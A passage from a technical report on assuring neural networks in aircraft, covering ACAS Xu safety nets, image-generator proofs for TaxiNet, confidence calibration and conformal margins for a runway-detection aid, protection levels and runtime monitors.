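| States in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Agreement of the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections in the store | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

(1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.)

Christensen and colleagues report size reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical. They measured these against the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, but the simplified systems have much smaller tables, which Julian and Kochenderfer put at 40.6 MB for the horizontal and 1.22 GB for the vertical. Compared with those tables, the reductions are about eightfold and fivefold.

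Even that comparison favors the Safety Nets, because the tables hold a score for every advisory, while DLR's Safety Nets output only the best one. A plain list with one byte per state would store the same output in about 2 MB and 36 MB. The study is therefore good evidence that a Safety Net can match a table exactly, but weak evidence that it saves memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact store would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

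The full systems are also much larger. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. DLR estimates that a comparable grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion states for each network instead of 53,792. For the vertical system, the grid would have about 130 million states instead of 4 million. If a horizontal network still disagreed with the table on 0.35 per cent of states, it would need about 4 million corrections instead of about 190.

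#### Between the grid points

The network's exact agreement with the table holds only at the grid points. Bearings in the horizontal grid are 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft at 4 degrees falls between two of them. DLR's system rounds this to 0 and gives the table's answer for an aircraft dead ahead. That answer matches the table, but nobody has shown that it is right for an aircraft at 4 degrees. Feeding the unrounded bearing to the network would be worse, because a network that agrees with the table at 0 and 9 degrees can still issue a different advisory in between.

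An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, does cover the space between grid points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, its designers divided the states into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a solver checked whether the network could issue an advisory inconsistent with the table at any point inside. Boxes where the solver could not rule this out went into the store. This guarantee is stronger, but the designers gave it only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation left.

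#### Whether the table is right

Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net fully meets EASA's objective for a generalisation bound, because engineers have checked every permitted input against the table and corrected every error. For a finite table, this is a better argument than any statistical test could provide. The system may still not be approved, because a wrong advisory could be catastrophic, which would probably put the component above EASA's current limit of DAL C.

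The argument also depends on the table being correct. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties against the ACAS Xu tables and found that four fail in at least one table. For example, after an advisory to turn right, the table does not always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex had proved this property only for a network used after "clear of conflict", and the table for that network also satisfies it, so the results do not contradict each other. When a table fails a property, someone still has to decide which of the two is wrong.

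Boniol and colleagues also question whether a network is needed. They stored the advisories as binary decision diagrams, which save space by merging repeated patterns of yes-or-no choices. Each table shrank from 944 MB to less than 3 MB with no errors. Like DLR's Safety Nets, the diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several aircraft at once. When there is only one other aircraft to avoid, the diagrams look like the simpler choice.

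### Camera images and local robustness

A camera system has no table to check against. The small taxiing network from the first section takes images of only 8 by 16 pixels, but with 256 shades of grey per pixel there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Almost all of them are noise, and no formula specifies which ones show a runway.

Engineers can still prove something about the surroundings of a single image. A network is locally robust at an image x if small changes do not alter its answer:

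if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i, then x′ gets the same answer as x

The definition also applies to other inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested it at five states of one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, no change up to δ = 0.1 altered the advisory, while at the other two a change of 0.05 could alter it.

The invented runway aid outputs a set of positions, so the requirement needs a tolerance. It might say that no predicted corner may move by more than one pixel if no pixel changes by more than 2 per cent of full brightness (illustrative numbers). Bougacha and colleagues note that researchers have proved robustness for similar networks, which locate key points in images to work out an aircraft's position.

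A proof like this assumes that the network's answer for the original image is correct and that real disturbances stay within δ. Sensor noise might stay within δ, but a shadow across the runway changes some pixels by far more than 2 per cent. So does moving the aircraft slightly, because the runway's edges then fall on different pixels. If δ were large enough to cover shadows, it would also cover images in which the runway has vanished, and no network could pass. Each proof also covers only one test image and its close variations, so proofs for 7,700 test images leave out any image that is not very close to one of them.

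### TaxiNet and the image generator

Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway requires a description of the image the camera would produce from each position. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying key-point networks, observes that few studies of complete control systems handle camera images directly. Most replace the camera with a simpler model.

The standard example is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from a wing camera, like the taxiing network in the first section. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

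In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues proved a looser requirement for a small version of the network. They took 10,000 simulator images along a 200-metre stretch of one runway and shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels. They used these to train a generator, a second network that produces an image for a given position and heading. Two further inputs vary details such as where the white centreline dashes fall.

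Joining the generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which is few enough for reachability analysis. The team ran this analysis over 16,384 cells of position and heading, and showed that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway and pointing roughly along it will stay on the runway. If its heading is within 10 degrees of the centreline, it will be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

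The proof covers only images the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could produce. The distances were generally small, but the training images all came from the same simulator and the same stretch of runway. The proof therefore does not cover night, when the similar network described in the first section made much larger errors.

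*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications. The original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels. The generator in the proof is a smaller network trained to imitate the first generator, which imitates a simulator that only approximates a camera.

Newer generators make the assumption easier to inspect. The two extra inputs in the TaxiNet proof have no defined physical meaning, so a range of values for them doesn't correspond to any particular range of conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses physical quantities such as lighting instead. Its generator reproduced unseen simulator images of taxiing and emergency braking more faithfully than older generators did.

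They attempted proofs only for the braking system. They classified every starting state as safe or potentially unsafe when they used an older generator and greyscale images, whereas the best previous method had left 38 per cent undecided. They classified over 80 per cent of the states when they used their own generator and colour images.

This approach would suit the runway aid, because the generator's inputs could be the rows of the aid's ODD table, such as sun angle and visibility. A proof would then state the conditions it covers in the same terms as the ODD, though it would still depend on how faithfully the generator draws them. A generator also inherits the simulator's gaps, such as the missing reflections on wet tarmac, so the aircraft would need some other way to detect images in flight that the generator could not produce.

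## Calibrating confidence scores, error bounds and alert thresholds

Developers run tests and proofs on a network before it flies. In flight, the pilot and any other system that uses the displayed position also need an indication of whether it is reliable at that moment. Developers can attach a probability or an error margin to each output, or blank the display when the output looks unreliable. To set up any of these, they compare the frozen model's outputs with the correct answers on held-out images.

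### From a raw score to a probability

The last layer of a simple detection network produces a number z for each possible detection, and a fixed function squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The network is not guaranteed to be right on 95 per cent of the new images it scores at 0.95, even though the score looks like a probability. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that detectors' scores often overstate or understate the true uncertainty.

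To check the scores, developers must first define a correct detection. For the invented runway aid, a detection might count as correct if all four corners are within 5 pixels of their true positions. A score calibrated to that definition would be too high for a user who needs the corners within 2 pixels. The developers then group held-out images with similar scores and plot the share of correct detections in each group against the group's average score. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a perfectly calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points lie below it.

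Suppose a network makes 600 detections with 95 per cent confidence and gets 90 per cent of them right, and another 400 with 70 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right. Both points lie below the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here that is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest single gap, is 0.10.

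Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides z by a constant T before squeezing it:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

For a network that chooses among several classes, the equivalent is pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T). A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme. Developers pick the T that makes the held-out results most probable, which in this example is about 1.4. Scores of 0.95 then become 0.89, scores of 0.70 become 0.65, and the calibration error falls to 0.024. It doesn't reach zero because the first group needs a temperature of 1.34 and the second needs 2.09. The developers should measure the remaining error on fresh images, since they chose T to fit the held-out ones.

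### What a good average can hide

Suppose the runway aid scores every image at 0.95. In ordinary light, which accounts for 98 per cent of images, it is right 96 per cent of the time. In low sun, which accounts for the other 2 per cent, it is right only 46 per cent of the time. Overall it is right on 95 per cent of images, so its expected calibration error is zero. Yet a pilot approaching in low sun would see a position that is wrong more often than right, with a confidence of 0.95. (These numbers are illustrative.)

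A separate reliability diagram for each difficult condition would reveal miscalibration in that condition. Measuring accuracy in low sun to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 independent low-sun images, which means collecting about 20,000 images if conditions appear in their usual proportions.

The constant score in the example also cannot separate good outputs from bad ones, however well calibrated it is. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) therefore measure sharpness as well as calibration. A position prediction is sharp if its stated spread is small. A developer could calibrate a useless system by stating a very large spread for every image, so a calibration error means little without a measure of sharpness.

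### How conformal prediction sets a margin

Conformal prediction produces an error margin instead of a probability, and it works with any trained model. For the runway aid it could go as follows:

1. The developer takes 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, the developer records the largest error among the four corners, in pixels. This is the image's error score, which has nothing to do with the network's confidence score.
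3. The developer sorts the 999 error scores and takes the 950th smallest as the margin.
4. In flight, the system draws a circle with that radius around each predicted corner.

If the new image is like the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, and 950 of those places are within the margin. All four true corners will therefore lie inside their circles with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The method needs no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

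In general, with n held-out cases and an error allowance of α, the margin is the score at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, state the guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(error ≤ margin) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

with the upper limit applying when no two scores are equal.

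An allowance of 10⁻⁵ needs at least 99,999 cases. With exactly that many, k is 99,999, so the margin is the largest error in the set. With fewer, k exceeds the number of cases, and the method gives no finite margin.

Even 99,999 cases provide less assurance than they seem to, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the aircraft carries the margin from just one. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the actual coverage for one fixed set. For 999 cases and a 5 per cent allowance, the actual coverage is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of 95 per cent. For 99,999 cases and an allowance of 10⁻⁵, there is a 37 per cent chance that the margin fails more often than allowed. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300,000 cases, the same number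 as the failure-free test hours needed to show a rate of 10⁻⁵. Conformal prediction therefore still needs a large amount of data to show that an event is very rare.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

The argument from ranks holds only if the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Errors cluster within an approach, so images from one approach are not exchangeable with images from the next. The developer should take one image from each of 999 approaches, or treat each approach as one case and record its largest error.

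Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee doesn't apply to each condition separately. If the margin is allowed to fail on 5 per cent of approaches, and 2 per cent of approaches have low sun, it could fail on every low-sun approach and 3 per cent of the others and still meet the guarantee. The 95 per cent applies to a long series of mixed approaches, so a pilot who can see that the sun is low has no reason to apply it to that approach.

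*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) describes such averages as dangerously misleading in safety-critical work, because safe decisions elsewhere can offset the risk of a dangerous one. Its example is a medical policy that is safe on average but unsafe for the patients it sends to surgery. For the runway aid, the failure rate that matters is likewise the margin's failure rate on images for which the aid shows a position. If the display goes blank on some images, that rate can differ from the overall 5 per cent.

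A developer can calculate a separate margin for each condition. For low sun, this would take 999 low-sun approaches. The aircraft's software would also have to select the right margin. This is feasible for sun angle, which software can calculate from the time, position and heading, but much harder for worn paint and impossible for a condition nobody listed.

### Trials on runway and spacecraft images

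Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to runway detection with the LARD images. They trained two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images. Each detector draws a box around the runway, and a second network then looks for the runway's corners inside that box, so a box that cuts off part of the runway can ruin the position estimate. The detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual measure, which is based on overlap between the predicted and true boxes. When the predicted box also had to contain the whole runway, both scored about 1 out of 100.

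The researchers then used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes, aiming for at least 70 per cent of them to contain the whole runway. A box has four sides, so they allowed each side to fail in 7.5 per cent of cases, which limits the total to 30 per cent even if no two sides ever fail together. This is the Bonferroni correction. They tried adding a fixed number of pixels and adding a percentage of the box's size:

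| Detector | Enlargement | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels |

All four versions exceeded the target, probably because the sides often fail together and the Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case. The trial shows that the method works and that the margins at this target are small. But a system that may cut off the runway in 30 per cent of images falls far short of what an authority would approve, and a stricter target would need wider margins. The test images were also mostly synthetic, so the results are weak evidence of coverage on a real approach.

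Chenni and colleagues trained a network to locate 11 points on a spacecraft, calibrated its error margins on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. The actual coverage fell well below the stated level. In up to 43.5 per cent of the test images, the system gave a plausible set of positions that did not include the true one, with no sign of the failure in its output.

They then used an image-translation network to make the synthetic calibration images look like the real ones. The network changes textures and lighting but is meant to leave the spacecraft where it was, so the original labels stay valid. This reduced the silent failures to at most 3.3 per cent and restored the stated coverage for error allowances of 10 per cent or more. Runway developers could try the same approach, since they also have many labelled synthetic images and few real ones. But it needs unlabelled real images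 from the relevant conditions, so it would not have helped with weather that no camera had recorded.

### Stating the uncertainty of a position

The runway aid's users need a position in metres, but a one-pixel error can correspond to very different errors in metres. At 2 kilometres, a sideways error of one pixel is about 2 metres, and a runway 20 metres wide spans only 8.9 pixels. If the software judged distance from that width alone, a one-pixel error in the width would change the estimate by 200 to 250 metres. The camera therefore measures sideways position much more accurately than distance.

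Valentin and colleagues trained a network to predict the position of each runway corner and a spread showing how uncertain that position is. They used 10,093 LARD images for training and 1,261 for validation, cropped closely around the runway. The typical predicted spread was about 1 pixel, and the average error was 0.8 pixels for the version they studied most closely. The spreads were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest widening them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. Because they split the images at random, the same runways probably appear in both sets, so the calibration may be worse on an unfamiliar runway.

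In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues at Airbus (2026) added spread estimates to a network that was already trained. They froze the network, trained extra layers to predict the spread of each corner, and multiplied the spreads by a temperature fitted on held-out images. The predicted corners don't change, so an applicant may not have to repeat earlier tests.

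For the larger of two YOLO-NAS networks tested on a public benchmark of photographs of people, the temperature brought the stated spreads closer to the typical size of the errors, but it increased the average gap between stated and actual coverage from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The method was based on a bell curve, which fitted the errors poorly because very large ones, such as those from mistaking a left ankle for a right one, were too common. Using a distribution that allows for more large errors reduced the gap to 0.2 points. The bell curve fitted much better on Airbus's own landing images, probably because runway corners are harder to confuse.

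Confidence scores were also less well calibrated for small objects than for large ones, which matters because a runway looks small from a distance. The Airbus team gave small objects more weight in training, which made calibration more even across sizes.

Good calibration in pixels did not carry over fully to the aircraft's position. Klushyn and colleagues give two reasons. Their software treats the relation between pixels and position as a straight line, which is a poor approximation when the runway is small in the image. In the width example above, one pixel too few adds 250 metres to the estimated distance and one pixel too many removes 200. The software also treats the camera's lens and mounting as perfectly known. The earlier *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) had found that the straight-line method usually gave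 sharp and calibrated positions and ran about a hundred times faster than two alternatives. The two findings are compatible if the method works at moderate range and fails at long range.

Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) estimated a taxiing aircraft's position by combining camera images over time with speed and heading (*Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*). They tested the system on 60 simulated journeys around Ohio University Airport. The median error was 0.07 metres sideways and 1.95 metres along the route. After recalibration, the stated coverage differed from the actual coverage by 4.5 percentage points on average. The tests covered only one airport in one simulator, so other airports might need their own calibration.

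Stated uncertainty matters most when another system combines the position with other measurements, because the source with the lower stated uncertainty gets more weight. Suppose the satellite position has a typical error of 4 metres and the camera position has one of 6 metres. Combined with the right weights, they give an error of 3.3 metres. If the camera system reports an error of 2 metres instead of 6, its position gets 80 per cent of the weight and the combined error rises to 4.9 metres, which is worse than using the satellite position alone.

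### Protection levels and the consistency test

Satellite navigation has a stricter way of stating uncertainty. A receiver calculates a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with very high probability even if one measurement has an undetected fault. Each operation has an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the crew may use the position. Otherwise the system signals that it is unavailable. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) explains that a protection level above the alert limit can still be a correct bound, but is too wide for the operation.

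The receiver first checks that its measurements agree with each other. Valentin and colleagues adapted this consistency test to runway corners. The corners' real positions are known from a database, so the software finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the four predicted corners best, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. It divides each gap between predicted and calculated coordinates by the stated spread σ and adds up the squares:

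S = Σ (gap / σ)²

Four corners give eight coordinates. Estimating the aircraft's position and orientation uses six, which leaves two for checking. If nothing is wrong and the stated spreads are accurate, S exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 23 gives one false alarm in about 100,000 images.

That calculation depends on good calibration. If the true errors are 20 per cent larger than stated, the same threshold gives 34 times as many false alarms. If the stated errors are too large, the test misses more faults.

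In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could fit both that error and the runway's known shape, so the test caught it. When the researchers introduced the same error into their other images, S was clearly separate from its normal values. But the test cannot catch errors that are consistent with each other. If a knock turns the camera half a degree, all four corners move together, and a slightly different aircraft position and orientation explain them almost perfectly. The test would also miss the error if the network found a parallel runway of the same size instead.

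Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, worked out the protection level that goes with this test. For each direction it is

PL = g × λ + k × σ

The second term covers ordinary errors, where σ is the spread of the position in that direction and k is about 4.6 with the study's settings. The first term covers a hidden fault. In it, λ is how inconsistent a faulty corner can make the measurements and still have a set chance of passing the test, and g is how far the position moves for each unit of inconsistency. The software calculates g for every corner and uses the largest value.

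The team simulated a camera approaching a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with a spread of 1 pixel on each image coordinate. It set both the false-alarm rate and the allowed risk of an undetected dangerous error at 10⁻⁵. At 2 kilometres, the protection level was over 700 metres along the approach and between 24 and 52 metres sideways and vertically. When other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, the levels fell to under 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. With an illustrative vertical alert limit of 10 metres, the runway aid could show a position at that range only if other instruments supplied the orientation.

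The improvement assumes the supplied orientation is exact. An error of a tenth of a degree in pitch would move the estimated height by 3.5 metres at 2 kilometres. Using more points along the runway's edges can also narrow the bound. At 1 kilometre, without outside orientation data, going from 4 points to 30 reduced the along-track level from over 400 metres to under 26.

The weakest input is the fault rate. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but nobody has comparable records for neural networks, so Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each corner is badly wrong in one image in 10,000, independently of the others. Under that assumption, the test may miss about one fault in 80. If the true rate were one in 1,000, two corners would be wrong at once in 6 images per million. The method cannot protect against these double faults with only four corners, and at that rate they would use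 up more than half the allowed risk. A shared cause such as glare could make them even more common. Zhu and colleagues built their approach simulator partly to supply the error data that such bounds need, but a simulator cannot supply the real fault rate, so for now the formula is more reliable than the numbers it produces.

### Choosing when to blank the display

The runway aid blanks its display when the score falls below a threshold. Raising that threshold hides more wrong positions, which reduces missed hazards, but it also hides more correct ones, which causes more nuisance alerts. The table gives illustrative results for 100,000 approaches, on 100 of which the aid would mislead the pilot if the display never went blank.

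| Blank the display below | Misleading approaches still shown | Good approaches blanked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 500 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 5,000 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 20,000 |

At one approach per flight hour, the aid's safety targets allow 1 misleading display and 100 blank ones in 100,000 approaches. No threshold meets both limits. The lowest meets the limit for blank displays but produces 60 times the allowed number of misleading ones. The highest meets the limit for misleading displays but produces 200 times the allowed number of blank ones. Even its one misleading display in 100,000 approaches is weak evidence of a rate of 10⁻⁵.

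Machine-learning developers often settle such trade-offs with a standard formula. Klushyn and colleagues discard unreliable points at the threshold that maximises the share of bad points caught minus the share of good points lost. That is reasonable for discarding one point among many. Applied to the table, the formula would select a threshold of 0.90, at which the display would show four times as many misleading positions as the target allows. The formula does not account for how harmful a misleading display is compared with a blank one. Moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 prevents 16 misleading approaches but adds 4,500 needless blanks, or about 280 for each misleading approach prevented. Moving it from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 5,000 for each one prevented.

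The threshold determines the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults, so the developer who trained the network should not choose it alone. The safety assessment should set limits on both, with advice from pilots on how many blanks they would tolerate before they stopped paying attention, and the authority should agree to the limits before anyone sees the scores. The developer can then look for a threshold that meets both limits and confirm it on images that were not used to choose it. Bruvik and colleagues follow a similar order, calculating the test threshold and protection level from the permitted false alarms and missed faults.

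If no threshold works, as in the table, the applicant can improve the network or narrow the ODD. The applicant could also argue that frequent blanks are harmless because the pilot is looking out of the window, but that would reopen the safety assessment and require evidence about pilots.

### Calibration, accuracy and bias

Calibration would not improve the results in the table. Temperature scaling changes every score but keeps them in the same order, so with a temperature of 1.4, a threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.89 and the display goes blank on the same images. The predicted corners don't move either. A network that is wrong on one image in ten will still be wrong that often after calibration, although other systems can make better use of its calibrated scores, as in the satellite example.

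Calibration can also become invalid when conditions change. Klushyn and colleagues ran their system on a foggy landing at Charlotte, which differed from its training data. The system failed on several images, and its stated spreads did not consistently widen. The errors measured on held-out images reflected only familiar conditions, which did not include fog.

Unlike calibration, correcting a systematic bias makes the output more accurate. Suppose the runway aid places the runway 3 pixels too far left on average, with a random spread of 4 pixels. Its typical error is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Calibration alone would set the stated error to 5 pixels, which is correct but doesn't reduce the actual error. Shifting every output 3 pixels to the right reduces the error to 4 pixels, and the developer can then calibrate the stated spread to match.

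Subtracting the bias works only if it is stable or depends on something the system can measure. If shadows shift the estimate 3 pixels left in the morning and 3 pixels right in the afternoon, the average bias is zero, so the developer has to correct for morning and afternoon separately. A correction fitted to a few runways may also be wrong for the next one. Because a bias correction changes the position the pilot sees, the developer has to repeat the accuracy tests with the correction in place. Changing the temperature used to scale confidence scores doesn't affect the position, but it changes when the display goes blank unless the developer adjusts the threshold to match.

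## Detecting unreliable outputs during flight

A frozen network gives an answer for every image, including images unlike any its developers tested. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks during flight whether the aircraft should use that answer. Because the aircraft doesn't have the correct answer to compare against, the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the flight conditions, the look of the image, changes in the output over time, or a second sensor.

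### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the ODD, some of which a pilot can't judge by eye. The invented runway aid would need several such checks:

| ODD parameter | How the aircraft could check it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and glide path angle | Satellite position and a runway database | Unavailable if the satellite signal is lost |
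| Sun angle | Time, position and heading | Needless alerts when cloud hides the sun |
| Visibility | The airfield's weather report | May be out of date; many small airfields issue none |
| Runway markings | Runway database | Probably has no record of worn paint |
| Lens contamination | Marks that stay still while the scene moves | A thin, even film leaves no distinct marks |

The distance should not come from the aid itself. If the network misidentifies a road as the runway, the calculated distance is wrong too, and may well fall within the limits.

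Most of these checks are simple rules, so engineers can specify and test them like any other software. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests one on LARD images. The check accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within limits for sideways position, roll, pitch and yaw. It ignores weather because LARD has no weather records. In flight, a check would also have to leave out any condition in the ODD table that can't be measured on board.

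### Measuring how unusual an image is

An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image resembles the training images. Comparing images directly is difficult. Cima and colleagues point out that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and that realistic images are a tiny, irregular part of all the possible combinations. Engineers therefore summarise each image in a few numbers.

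The detector in the LARD study uses four properties: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It works as follows:

1. Engineers calculate each property m for every training image, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They fit a beta distribution to the values of each property. Its density is f(m) = mᵃ⁻¹(1 − m)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b), where a and b set the position and width of the peak, and B(a, b) makes the total probability 1.
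3. They cut off the most extreme values, for instance 1 per cent, which leaves a range from q to Q for each property.
4. In flight, the monitor accepts an image only if qₖ ≤ mₖ ≤ Qₖ for all four properties.

Suppose a and b are both 5 for brightness, and the engineers cut off half a per cent at each end. The accepted range is then about 0.15 to 0.85, and a night image with a brightness of 0.05 is rejected. (These numbers are illustrative.)

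This detector needs little computing power, and engineers can see why it rejected an image. However, it measures the whole image. At 3 kilometres the runway spans only 6 of the 1,024 pixels across the aid's image, so glare that hides it may barely change the average brightness. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring parts of the image separately. They also warn against relying on measurements of corrected images. Software can brighten a dark image enough to pass the check without restoring the missing detail.

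An autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it, can pick up subtler differences. If x is the image and x̂ the rebuilt version, a large ‖x − x̂‖² suggests that the image is unlike the training images. However, the monitor is now a learned component too, and engineers can no longer easily say what it measures.

Another kind of monitor checks signals inside the runway detector. For each correct detection in training, engineers record the value of each signal in the network's last layer before the output. They group detections with similar values and store the lowest and highest value of each signal in each group. These ranges define a box for each group. A detection in flight is suspect if its values fall outside every box.

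### A test on runway images

The researchers trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, then tested it and the three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, drew its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. By this strict standard, it was wrong on about 20 per cent of images. The percentages below are calculated from the study's figures.

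| What the monitor checks | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected | Share wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Signals inside the network | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The researchers emphasise that the three monitors together caught about half the errors, but the monitors also discarded 41 per cent of the images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors, and the first two monitors did little better than chance. The accepted images were only slightly more reliable than the full set.

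The condition monitor did poorly because the conditions it checked hardly affected the detector's accuracy. The detector was right on 78 per cent of images outside the position limits and 80 per cent of those inside. The appearance monitor rejected 19 per cent of the test images. If each of its four ranges excluded 1 per cent of familiar images, it should have rejected at most 4 per cent. Twenty-two runways were probably too few to capture how much ordinary runways vary in appearance.

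The monitors were deliberately simple, and a detector for a real product should be wrong much less often. But the researchers conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The same researchers also altered the test images with fog, noise, blur and extra brightness. The table shows four cases. Each pair of figures gives the share of wrong images caught, then the share of correct images rejected.

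| Alteration | Detector wrong on | Appearance monitor | Internal-signal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Slight noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Medium blur, as through frosted glass | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

In heavy fog, the detector was still right on 71 per cent of the images, but the appearance monitor rejected nearly all of them. With the frosted blur, the detector was wrong much more often, but most of the images still looked normal by the four measures. Unusual images and detector errors therefore do not always coincide.

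Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge monitors by whether they discard wrong predictions. In their experiments, very good scores for detecting unusual inputs gave a false impression of safety and did not identify the monitor best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and adds that training data often include examples the network gets wrong. A monitor that treats all training images as safe will accept similar errors in flight. Guérin and colleagues found that removing such examples produced better monitors. The internal-signal monitor above uses this method.

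Detecting unusual images is still worthwhile, and Cima and colleagues treat it as essential. A network might be right in fog, but if the developer never tested it in fog, nobody has evidence of how often. The ODD then justifies an alert in fog even if the output is correct, although the table above counts that alert as a false alarm. An applicant needs both measures, because the safety assessment depends on how many dangerous errors get past the monitor, and the test evidence is valid only if the network stays within the conditions that evidence covers.

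### Checking outputs against physics and other sensors

A plausibility monitor checks whether an output makes physical sense. Agogino and colleagues give the example of a network whose output must not fluctuate:

|yₜ − yₜ₋₁| ≤ θ

where yₜ is the current output, yₜ₋₁ the previous one and θ the largest permitted change. They describe a NASA tool, FRET, that translates requirements written in restricted English into logical formulas. Other tools can turn those formulas into monitors. This works only for quantities the aircraft can observe. Another of their sample requirements is that a component classify at least half the images correctly in each second. Testers can check this in a simulator, but a monitor in flight doesn't have the correct classifications.

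The runway aid takes ten images a second. If the aircraft drifts sideways at no more than 5 metres a second, its true position changes by at most half a metre between images. At 2 kilometres, though, an error of one pixel shifts the estimated position by about 2 metres, so the alarm threshold θ might have to be 10 metres to avoid constant alarms. The monitor would still detect a sudden 60-metre jump in the estimate from the runway to a parallel taxiway.

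Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors from persistent ones. An isolated error is a quirk of one image, and changing a single pixel might remove it. Errors persist when the aircraft has entered conditions with little training data, so the network is likely to get the next images wrong too. A monitor that checks for jumps in the calculated position catches the isolated errors, which the aid's six-out-of-ten rule would mostly have absorbed anyway. But it never raises an alarm if the network mistakes the taxiway for the runway from the first image onwards, because the calculated position then changes smoothly all the way down.

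The consistency test by Valentin and colleagues can catch one badly placed corner even if the error persists, but it can't catch an error that shifts all the corners together. The aircraft needs information from outside the image to detect that kind of error.

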